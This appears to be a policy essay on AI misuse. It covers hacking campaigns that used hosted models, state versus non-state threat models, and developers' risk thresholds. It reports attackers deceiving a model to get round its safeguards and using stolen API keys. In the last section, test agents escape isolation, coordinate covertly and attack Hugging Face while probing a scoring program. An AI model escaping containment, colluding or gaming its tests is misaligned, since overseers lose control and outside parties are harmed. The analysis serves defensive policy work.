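Individuals and most criminal groups still lack the compute to train a model like K3, but that doesn't stop them from using one. Compute requirements make it expensive to run the largest open models privately, but barely limit the use of hosted models or small ones.

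A small actor also can't afford to run a large model privately for many users at once. Hyperstack's 32 H100s could handle up to 49 requests at a time, with memory for about 140,000 tokens shared among them. A group would need about 100 such clusters, or 3,300 chips, to handle 5,000 requests at once in the same way, costing $57 million a year. Better engineering and newer chips would reduce that, but Runpod says Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for a production service.

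Most crimes don't need that kind of service. Writing a million fraudulent messages of 500 tokens each with hosted K3 would cost about $7,500, plus a charge for the instructions. The hosting company might notice a customer doing this. A model running on a gaming graphics card could write the same messages more slowly, and nobody would be in a position to notice.

Changing K3 is harder than using it. Ordinary training needs roughly 16 bytes of memory per weight, because the computer must store corrections and other records alongside the weights. For K3 that comes to about 45 terabytes, the memory of 560 H100s. Other methods need less memory because they train only a small set of added weights, and Runpod lists fine-tuning as possible on its eight-chip server. A small actor can also wait for someone else to publish a modified version, which it then needs only enough hardware to run.

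## Espionage and extortion with hosted models

Two of the best-documented hacking campaigns of 2025 used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can write commands and run them on a computer. A group that Anthropic believes worked for the Chinese state used it for espionage, and a lone criminal used it for extortion. Neither campaign needed a private copy of a model or rented chips.

### One product, two attackers

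Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign by a group that the company calls GTG-1002. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a handful of them.

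The operators built a program that divided each attack among several copies of Claude and tracked their progress. They deceived Claude about the purpose of the work. Claude looked for weaknesses in the targets' systems, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it took. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from searching to breaking in. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

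Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace and volume of activity, which peaked at several operations a second. This method probably overstates the model's share, because one human decision can set off thousands of requests. The model's output also exaggerated its successes. It included passwords that didn't work and public information presented as important discoveries, so people had to check the results.

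The extortion case comes from Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025). In about a month, one criminal may have hit at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, religious institutions and a defence contractor. The criminal threatened to publish stolen data rather than locking the victims' files, as ransomware gangs usually do. Claude scanned thousands of possible entry points, helped with the break-ins, studied the victims' finances to decide how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes.

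| | Espionage (GTG-1002) | Extortion |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Several operators, whom Anthropic links to the Chinese state | One criminal |
| Scale | About 30 targets | At least 17 organisations in a month |
| Human role | Chose targets, approved main steps, checked results | Set goals and supplied preferred methods |
| Known result | A handful of break-ins, stolen data | Stolen data, demands of $75,000 to $500,000 |
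| Detection | Sustained activity alerted Anthropic | Anthropic doesn't say |
| Response | Bans over ten days, warnings to victims | Bans, technical details shared with partners |

The lone criminal seems to have done better than the state group, but they had different aims. Spies want particular secrets from particular organisations, while an extortionist can attack whichever organisations turn out to be weakest. Anthropic also doesn't say whether any victims paid.

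The criminal was probably not a beginner, since they gave Claude a file of their preferred techniques. Jacob Klein, who heads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described the case in an interview quoted in OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. He said a sophisticated individual could now do what used to take a team.

### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Outsiders could not check the espionage report. Security organisations that disclose an attack often publish indicators of compromise, the digital traces that let others find out whether the same attackers have been in their systems. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that Anthropic published none. Anthropic also did not publish its evidence that the group worked for the Chinese state. China's Foreign Ministry responded that China does not support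 hacking.

Some critics suspected a commercial or political motive. The security researcher Daniel Card called the report "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that Yann LeCun, then at Anthropic's competitor Meta, told a worried US senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him. He meant that established companies exaggerate dangers to get rules that suit them.

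Others doubted that the model could have done so much alone. According to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*, researchers had found that AI agents could not yet complete tasks with many steps without human input. They also thought the agents were little better at automating attacks than decades-old hacking tools.

Later tests weaken this last objection. Woodward and Rogoyski cite tests that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026, in which models attacked a simulated company network. The best public model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best one 18 months earlier, and a full attempt cost about £65. None finished the attack, though the strongest closed models mostly did in a similar simulation, which testers used for Kimi K3 in July. These results can't prove what an older model did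 in September 2025, but they make Anthropic's description more plausible.

The complaint about missing evidence was stronger, and Anthropic has since partly addressed it. Its September 2026 threat report includes indicators of compromise for several cases. One involves a Russian-speaking espionage group that used hotel Wi-Fi to reach its targets, a method Microsoft had described independently in July. Microsoft's description supports Anthropic's account of how this group worked, but not its estimate of how much the model did in the earlier campaign.

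### What still stood in the way

The spies and the extortionist didn't need advanced chips, a training team or training data, because Anthropic had already used all three to build its model. Kyle Chan writes in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* that access to a frontier model costs several hundred dollars. A single $75,000 ransom would have covered that more than a hundred times.

Account checks kept neither attacker out. If GTG-1002 worked from China, where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude, it got round a country-wide ban. Such checks are better at stopping people without ready access to false identities, which spies and professional criminals usually have.

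Monitoring eventually led to both attackers losing their accounts, but by then GTG-1002 had broken into several organisations and the extortionist may have hit 17. A ban by one developer also mostly delays attackers, since other models are available. One advantage of monitoring over chip export controls is that the developer can see who the victims are. Anthropic warned organisations attacked by GTG-1002, whereas a chip seller usually doesn't know what its customers do with the chips.

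The model was unreliable, so the espionage group had to spend time checking its output. An experienced hacker can do this checking fairly easily. A beginner would soon discover that a password doesn't work, but might not realise that a supposed secret has been on a public website for years. Unreliability will be less of an obstacle as models improve.

The targets' defences probably mattered most. GTG-1002 attacked about 30 organisations, and Anthropic could confirm success at only a few. Woodward and Rogoyski note that AI-assisted campaigns have so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and outdated software. AI helps attackers find these weaknesses faster, but in their view it doesn't yet get them into a well-maintained system. Good maintenance also helps against attackers whose models no developer can monitor.

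### Other people's accounts

Some attackers in 2026 avoided account checks by using someone else's accounts. Programs access a hosted model using an API key, a string of characters that identifies the paying customer. Companies sometimes leave these keys in public code or mobile apps by mistake, and criminals search for them.

In spring 2026, according to Anthropic, a French-speaking hacker with political motives ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. Working alone, the hacker targeted 42 European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers, and got into at least 14. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, stole an AI key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack others.

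Someone who steals an API key can use computing power at the owner's expense and under the owner's name. The owner has already passed any identity check, so the developer has to notice that an apparently legitimate customer is behaving strangely.

Criminals now sell stolen access to hosted models. Security Affairs' *Google*, which summarises findings Google published in February 2026, says most attackers can't build their own models, so they rely on established services. Xanthorox, which its sellers advertised as a private AI for criminals, ran on commercial and open-source tools.

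Buyers in this market also get cheated. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold discounted access to Claude, but gave customers a different model and stole their Anthropic credentials. Stolen keys also give access only to what their owners were allowed to use. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but never got access.

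### New abilities or more attacks

Developers disagree, at least in emphasis, about what attackers gain. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) concludes that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and get no novel offensive capability from its models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) likewise describes productivity gains in researching targets, tricking people and writing malware. By May the group saw a move towards industrial-scale use. Anthropic goes further and claims that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers.

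The disagreement is partly about what counts as new. Chan distinguishes greater speed and scale from abilities that an individual or group previously lacked. A technique professionals have used for 20 years is still a new ability for someone who could not have carried it out before. According to Anthropic's August 2025 report, people with few technical skills used Claude to develop ransomware, which would once have taken years of training.

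There is strong evidence that AI increases the volume of attacks. One ShinyHunters affiliate copied over 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, and Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all the work. Cheaper labour also changes which victims are worth attacking. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of bringing in $100,000, so it earns $10,000 on average. If the work costs $20,000, the criminal loses money on average. If AI cuts the cost to $2,000, the same attack makes an average profit of $8,000.

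There is less evidence of techniques that are new to everyone. Anthropic says none of its 2026 cases depended on an entirely novel technique. But the hacktivist exploited a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress, and a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates used Claude to find more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in network equipment in one month. Anthropic's statement may be accurate, because these were new flaws of familiar kinds, but defenders can't repair flaws they don't know about.

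*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 (6.5%) had used it to move between computers inside a victim's network. Most attackers therefore used the model to prepare, and few used it as GTG-1002 did.

The more worrying result is that the share of accounts with a risk score of medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues based each score on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the possible or actual harm. They concede that better detection may explain some of the rise. The score measures how much concern an account deserves, not whether its attacks succeeded.

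Anthropic goes too far in concluding from its 2026 cases that intent now distinguishes criminals from states more than sophistication does. AI clearly saves small groups labour, but GTG-1002 seems to have passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying, and the Russian-speaking group compromised at least three hotel Wi-Fi suppliers to reach selected guests. A lone extortionist has no such teams, little use for a diplomat's travel plans, and no government to protect them from arrest.

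### What developers can't see

All these reports describe misuse that a developer noticed on its own service. Anthropic acknowledges that it sees only what people do with Claude. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that an attacker may use different companies' models at different stages, so each company may see only part of an operation.

The published cases are also a selected sample of the misuse that developers detect. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. Guru and colleagues included only banned accounts they knew enough about to classify the techniques used. Neither source can show what proportion of misusers are criminals and what proportion work for states.

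Developers probably undercount skilled users the most. Suppose 100 careless attackers and 100 careful ones use a hosted model, and the developer catches 80% of the careless ones but only 10% of the careful ones. Nearly nine in ten of the attackers it bans will be careless, though they were only half of the total. GTG-1002 attracted attention because its activity was sustained. A state group that was more patient, or that ran a model on its own servers, would give a developer much less to notice.

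The same problem affects reassuring results. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models in the period its latest report covers, and it credits safeguards with greatly reducing the harm these models can do. But that period ended in August, when Fable 5 had been on general sale for only about two months, and the most skilled attackers might have escaped notice.

Evidence from outside the companies would help, but it is hard to collect. The National Cyber Security Centre's tests measure what models can do and don't show who misuses them. Police can count break-ins and ransom demands, but a victim's records rarely show whether a person or a model wrote the attacker's commands. Investigators may need the model developer's logs to tell the difference, and those logs don't exist if the attacker used a downloaded model.

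## Should threat models centre on states or on non-state actors?

Developers' records leave out the attackers nobody caught, so they can't show whether hostile states are a greater danger than criminals and terrorists. People who plan defences still have to decide, so they need a threat model, an explicit account of who might cause harm, by what route and with what resources. A government that mainly fears a rival army will spend on chip inspectors, but account checks and software updates will do more if its main fear is extortionists.

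### The case for small actors

In a Brookings collection of essays from its dialogue with Tsinghua University in Beijing, Kyle Chan argues for concentrating on non-state actors. He thinks small groups without experts may now be able to do what only militaries and other large state bodies once could. Hundreds or thousands of AI agents can also search for weaknesses at the same time, so a group no longer needs many members to attack many targets.

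Non-state groups are hard to deter. A government can threaten another government with retaliation, but it often can't identify an anonymous hacker. Zheng Lefeng, a Chinese contributor to the collection, calls non-state actors "the most unpredictable and least ignorable variable" in AI security. Zheng adds that counterterrorism has relied on watching physical materials, payments and hierarchical organisations. A group that wants uranium has to find a seller, pay for it and move it, whereas one that uses AI to plan an intrusion may need only an account.

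Chan also argues on practical grounds that Washington and Beijing could agree on common safeguards and warn each other about misusers, since neither wants terrorists to attack its power grid. Without such an agreement, a misuser can pick whichever country's models refuse least, which Chan calls "safety arbitrage". The shared interest makes cooperation easier, but it is weak evidence about the size of the danger, because people in a dialogue between rival states can discuss terrorists more comfortably than each other's armed forces.

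Chan's case is strongest for fraud and hacking, where known misuse supports it. His claim that AI can help unsophisticated groups develop biological or chemical weapons "at an expert level" goes beyond the evidence. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found that mid-2025 models gave novices no clear benefit.

### The case for states

Michael O'Hanlon, an American contributor, replies that controls on misuse will work only if the major powers act together instead of using advanced technologies against one another. Although his essay is about terrorists and criminals, he ends by urging China and Taiwan to find a formula for living side by side, which follows from that premise.

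A major state can wait decades, hide a programme on its own territory and pay for its failures. It also has the weapons needed to use certain knowledge. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes AI that could locate an enemy's submarines or mobile missile launchers. Locating them would weaken the threat of retaliation that helps prevent nuclear war, but only a state with missiles could exploit that.

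If the most dangerous abilities appear first in the largest models, only very rich actors will have them initially. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) projected that a single training run could reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, ten thousand times the compute used to train GPT-4. Such a run would need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and 5 gigawatts of power, which almost no company could afford.

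Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, worry most about humanity losing control of AI and don't rank states above other actors, but their comparison of four possible futures gives a good reason to watch states. In one future, the US government runs a national AI project and tries to control AI development worldwide. They rate the risk of misuse there as low, because the project could limit who gets its models, and the risk of war as high, because it would set off an arms race. In a future with light regulation, much like the present, they rate the risk of misuse as high and the risk of war as moderate. These ratings are only two researchers' judgement, but it is plausible that a measure that keeps AI away from terrorists can make war between states more likely.

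However, ability alone is a poor guide to what a state will do. Several governments have for decades been able to kill millions of people with nuclear weapons but have not done so, partly because others could retaliate.

### Deterring states and denying everyone else

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, recommends different approaches to states and terrorists. It argues that threats of retaliation can change a major state's intentions, but that terrorists are less predictable, so governments should limit what terrorists can do.

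Hendrycks and colleagues describe a situation among major states that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Any state that tries to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, must expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals could begin by spying on the project and quietly corrupting its training runs, then attack the data centre's cooling or power over the internet, and bomb it as a last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this threat already exists because large data centres are hard to hide or defend.

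Hendrycks and colleagues recommend tracking chips, protecting model weights and building safeguards into models to guard against terrorists and what they call "small pariah states". A seller of advanced chips would need a licence that names the buyer, and the buyer would have to report any resale. A chip could also use signal delays to estimate its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and shut down if it was in the wrong country.

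Tracking chips would do more to stop smuggling to states than to stop most small actors. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that restricting compute limits rogue actors because a model's training compute correlates very closely with its test results. That correlation describes what it takes to make a good model, but someone who downloads Kimi K3 benefits from Moonshot's training compute and can run the model on eight rented chips. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise the danger of open weights, so their protection against small actors depends mainly on developers guarding their weights and safeguards.

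The line between the two groups is also hard to draw. North Korea fits the description of a small pariah state, but it has nuclear weapons and skilled hackers, and it is harder to deny AI to North Korea than to a terrorist cell. Russia is too large for the description, yet governments that impose chip controls already treat it much like a pariah. It may be more useful to distinguish between actors that others can deter and those they can't, and some states belong in the second group.

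Barnett and Scher also point out that sabotage works as a deterrent only if developers' security is good enough to keep out non-state thieves but poor enough for rival states to see what is happening and interfere. On RAND's scale of attackers, that means security that stops a criminal syndicate but not a leading intelligence agency. A state that can get in to sabotage a model can probably also steal it.

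Qi Haotian, another Chinese contributor to the Brookings collection, objects to sharply dividing states from non-state actors. Models, data, skilled people and cloud services move between countries and institutions, and private companies often stand between a government's rules and a criminal's use of their products. He thinks the gravest risks arise when several weaknesses combine, such as powerful biological design tools, poor laboratory oversight and easy trade in materials across borders.

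### Expected harm with invented numbers

A simple calculation makes these positions easier to compare. For each class of actor,

expected harm per year = N × a × s × D,

where N is the number of actors with the means to try, a is the chance that one of them tries in a given year, s is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the average damage from a success. FAS's *Converging Risks* (2026), a report from the Federation of American Scientists, uses a similar formula, in which risk is threat times vulnerability times consequence. N and a belong to threat, D is the consequence, and s depends on both the attacker's ability and the target's vulnerability.

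All the numbers in this table are invented. They describe an unspecified type of serious cyberattack, and each product lists its factors in the order N, a, s, D.

| Situation | Small actors | States |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1,000 × 1% × 1% × $1 billion = $0.1 billion | 10 × 5% × 50% × $10 billion = $2.5 billion |
| A capable hosted model without safeguards | 20,000 × 1% × 3% × $1 billion = $6 billion | 10 × 5% × 60% × $10 billion = $3 billion |
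| The same model with account checks and monitoring | 5,000 × 1% × 2% × $1 billion = $1 billion | $3 billion |
| The same model with open weights | 15,000 × 1% × 3% × $1 billion = $4.5 billion | $3 billion |
| Open weights, with chip export controls on states | $4.5 billion | 10 × 5% × 50% × $10 billion = $2.5 billion |
| Open weights, with a credible threat of retaliation against states | $4.5 billion | 10 × 2% × 60% × $10 billion = $1.2 billion |

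Without AI, states cause 25 times as much expected harm as small actors. A model without safeguards puts small actors ahead, because many more of them can try and each attempt is more likely to succeed. States gain less because they already had experts. Account checks and monitoring reduce both the number of small actors who try and their chance of success, which puts states first again. These measures don't change the expected harm from states, which have their own models or can disguise their accounts. If the developer publishes the weights, most of the small actors regain the capability, and small actors again cause more expected harm than states.

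In this example, chip controls make states less dangerous by reducing s, and retaliation does so by reducing a, but neither affects small actors who use a finished model. Repairing software reduces s for everyone, and good backups reduce D. Planners who don't know which column is larger have good reason to start with these general defences.

The four terms aren't independent. The nuclear record suggests that groups seldom attempt what they expect to fail at, so a barrier that reduces s probably also reduces a. A model that makes success three times as likely may lead people to try who otherwise wouldn't have. Because the table holds a at 1% for small actors, it may understate both the harm from an unguarded model and the benefit of safeguards.

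Average damage also hides the rare disasters that could matter most. If AI added a 1% annual chance of a war that cost $1 trillion, the expected harm from states would rise by $10 billion a year, more than any figure in the table. If it added a 0.1% annual chance of a small group starting a pandemic that cost $10 trillion, the expected harm from non-state actors would rise by the same amount. Nobody can estimate either probability well enough to say which expected harm is larger.

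Whether a threat model should centre on states or non-state actors depends on the harm. Threat models for fraud and extortion should centre on non-state actors, because there are many possible offenders and each crime does limited damage. Threat models for attacks on nuclear forces should centre on states. Engineered pandemics are the hardest case, because a small group could in principle cause as much damage as a government.

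### EternalBlue and other ways across the line

Qi objects to treating the two classes as separate, as the table does. EternalBlue is a good historical example of his point. This program exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing to let an attacker run code on another computer without a password. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said it came from a collection stolen from the US National Security Agency. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it online in April 2017. Nobody has publicly established who they were.

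A month later the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, forcing British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In June Russian military intelligence used the same exploit in NotPetya, an attack aimed at Ukraine that also crippled companies elsewhere. The White House put the damage at $10 billion. Criminals also used EternalBlue to steal banking passwords and to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers.

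The tool passed from one state to two others and to criminals within months, through the Shadow Brokers, a group that may or may not have worked for a government. Hardware shortages did not slow its spread, because an exploit is a small file. A threat model that assigned the tool to "major states" would have been out of date the day the group published it.

The episode also gives some support to people who worry most about states. Criminals could download EternalBlue as easily as Russia could, but NotPetya did far more damage than any criminal's known use of it. Russian officers combined the exploit with a password-stealing tool and a malicious update to Ukrainian accounting software. In the model's terms, the leak raised N for everyone, while D still depended on who used the tool.

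Microsoft had repaired the flaw in March 2017, a month before the leak, so the exploit mostly worked against computers whose owners hadn't installed the update. Leaked model weights would be harder to deal with, because whoever had them could keep using the model to look for new flaws after defenders repaired the old ones.

A leak is also permanent, so even a modest annual risk accumulates. Suppose the guarded model in the table has a 10% chance of leaking each year, and a leak raises the expected harm from small actors from $1 billion to $4.5 billion a year. After ten years, the chance that the model has leaked is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and the expected harm from small actors is about $3.3 billion a year ($1 billion + 0.65 × $3.5 billion). If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights and then lost control of them, small actors would do the damage, but the developer could best have prevented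 it by defending against that service.

Governments also pass on abilities deliberately when they hire criminals or shelter them in return for useful work. These criminals gain better tools and face less risk of arrest, so both s and a rise. An open-weight release spreads abilities faster, without theft or a sponsor.

Falling costs can have the same effect without anyone handing anything over. Kembery cites a 2024 estimate that the cost of training a model to any fixed level would fall about a thousandfold in five years. Halving the required compute every 8.4 months would account for a factor of about 140, and the rest would have to come from cheaper computing. At that rate, a capability that only a large company could afford in 2024 would cost about as much as a family car in 2029. Kembery warns that progress could also stall. If it doesn't, a threat model that assigns a capability only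 to states or large companies needs a date after which that assumption no longer holds.

### Whom the developers' safety thresholds name

AI companies have to make assumptions about actors when they decide which abilities need extra protection. The table compares thresholds from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Threshold | Whom the model might help | What the company fears |
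|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel chemical or biological weapons | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Weapons of known kinds with catastrophic potential |
| Anthropic, novel chemical or biological weapons | A well-resourced team | Harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Anthropic, automated research | Any user, including teams with a leading state behind them, and company insiders | Threats to international security and sudden shifts of power |
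| OpenAI, High, biological and chemical | Novices with basic relevant training | More frequent attacks by non-state actors with known agents |
| OpenAI, Critical, biological and chemical | Experts, or nobody if the model can do the work itself | A new threat that could kill millions |
| OpenAI, High, cybersecurity | Nobody in particular | More attacks of existing kinds, on a larger scale |
| OpenAI, Critical, cybersecurity | "Unilateral actors" | Catastrophic hacking of military or industrial systems |

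Anthropic's first threshold is mainly about N. In an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic justified it by writing that such a model "could greatly increase the number of actors" able to cause this damage. The threshold for novel weapons is mainly about s and D. The test is whether a model could take the place of a leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, on a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs but lacks that specialist. Aum Shinrikyo was roughly this kind of team, since it had money and science graduates but not the right biologist. A smaller state's weapons programme could be one too, so the threshold does not separate states from other actors.

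Anthropic has changed how it describes this second group. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" (Anthropic, 2026). The current threshold for novel weapons doesn't mention states. In May 2026 Anthropic also replaced a description based on helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" with the test about replacing a leading specialist. It called this a clarification and said its earlier arguments that particular models fell below the threshold still applied. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, points out that Anthropic made this judgement alone. The new test looks harder to meet, because a model could substantially help a team of experts without replacing any of the world's best.

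OpenAI's rules give more weight to small actors for a different reason. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is "net new", meaning that the harm could not previously have been caused at that scale, for that cost or by that kind of actor. It gives the tools available in 2021 as an example of the earlier baseline. A novice who becomes able to make a known weapon meets this condition even if governments have long been able to make it, but a government that gets slightly better at something it could already do may not. This focus is sensible for a company, which can refuse a novice's requests but has little influence over an established weapons programme. However, it makes a list of such thresholds a poor guide to the total danger from states.

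The companies' security targets raise the conflict that Barnett and Scher identified. For novel weapons and automated research, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry reach roughly RAND's level 4, which should stop routine operations by leading state agencies. It says it can't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. In September 2024 Belfield wrote that no company met even level 3. If developers reached level 4, rival states would find it harder to watch and sabotage one another's projects, so the deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues describe would weaken. EternalBlue is a reason to accept weaker deterrence, because what one state steals may spread to other actors. Anthropic would relax the requirement between actors already bound by a credible safety regime, but no such regime exists.

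OpenAI (2026) said in May that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and said it would limit access to Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The limit is mainly meant to keep those abilities from outsiders, but OpenAI's own systems had shown a different danger a few weeks earlier.

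### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, intruders broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that its own AI agents had probably carried it out.

OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in what was supposed to be isolation. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published an investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than steal the answers.

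None of the barriers in the earlier cases applied to OpenAI. It had bought its chips legally, employed a skilled team and owned the weights, so it needed nobody's permission to use the models. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to ensure that chips go to "legitimate actors for legitimate purposes", and a company testing its own product would meet both conditions. Their paper discusses AI systems that escape control, but chip tracking and security against thieves do little about a system run by its lawful owner.

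The expected-harm model doesn't fit the attack well either. It begins with people who decide to cause harm, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI decided to attack Hugging Face. A better calculation would start with the number of tests and the chance that agents escape during each test. If a developer ran 1,000 tests a year and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of an escape, the chance of at least one escape that year would be 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Keeping the AI model from terrorists and foreign armies would not change the number of tests or the chance of an escape in each.

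FAS recommends asking whether each policy proposal treats people, people working with AI, or AI systems themselves as the relevant actor. It also warns that the line between a vulnerability and a threat may blur, because weak oversight can turn a powerful system into a danger. The July attack fits that description closely, but one incident is far too little evidence to rank developers' own agents against criminals or states as threats.

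OpenAI had warned of something like this in the framework it published in April 2025. Models with High hacking ability, it said, might get past the isolation and monitoring meant to contain them if they could also work for long periods without direction. The framework required safeguards against this before large-scale internal use. After the attack, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the incident had added urgency to its work on monitoring, alignment and containment. It also paused part of its training for two weeks.

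Governments could use the scarcity of chips to influence lawful developers as well as exclude others. Belfield proposes that governments let a company accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if it accepts risk assessments before big training runs, independent tests, and audits of its data centres. Barnett and Scher want governments to build the technical and legal means to halt dangerous AI development.

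How much such a scheme would have helped in July depends on its details. A risk assessment might have led OpenAI to isolate the agents better. A rule requiring approval before release would have come too late, because the agents attacked during testing. One kind of audit that Belfield describes shows inspectors whether a chip is busy but not what it is computing, so they would have seen an ordinary working cluster. Someone has to monitor what agents send and receive to catch them during an attack, and for now that is the developer's job.
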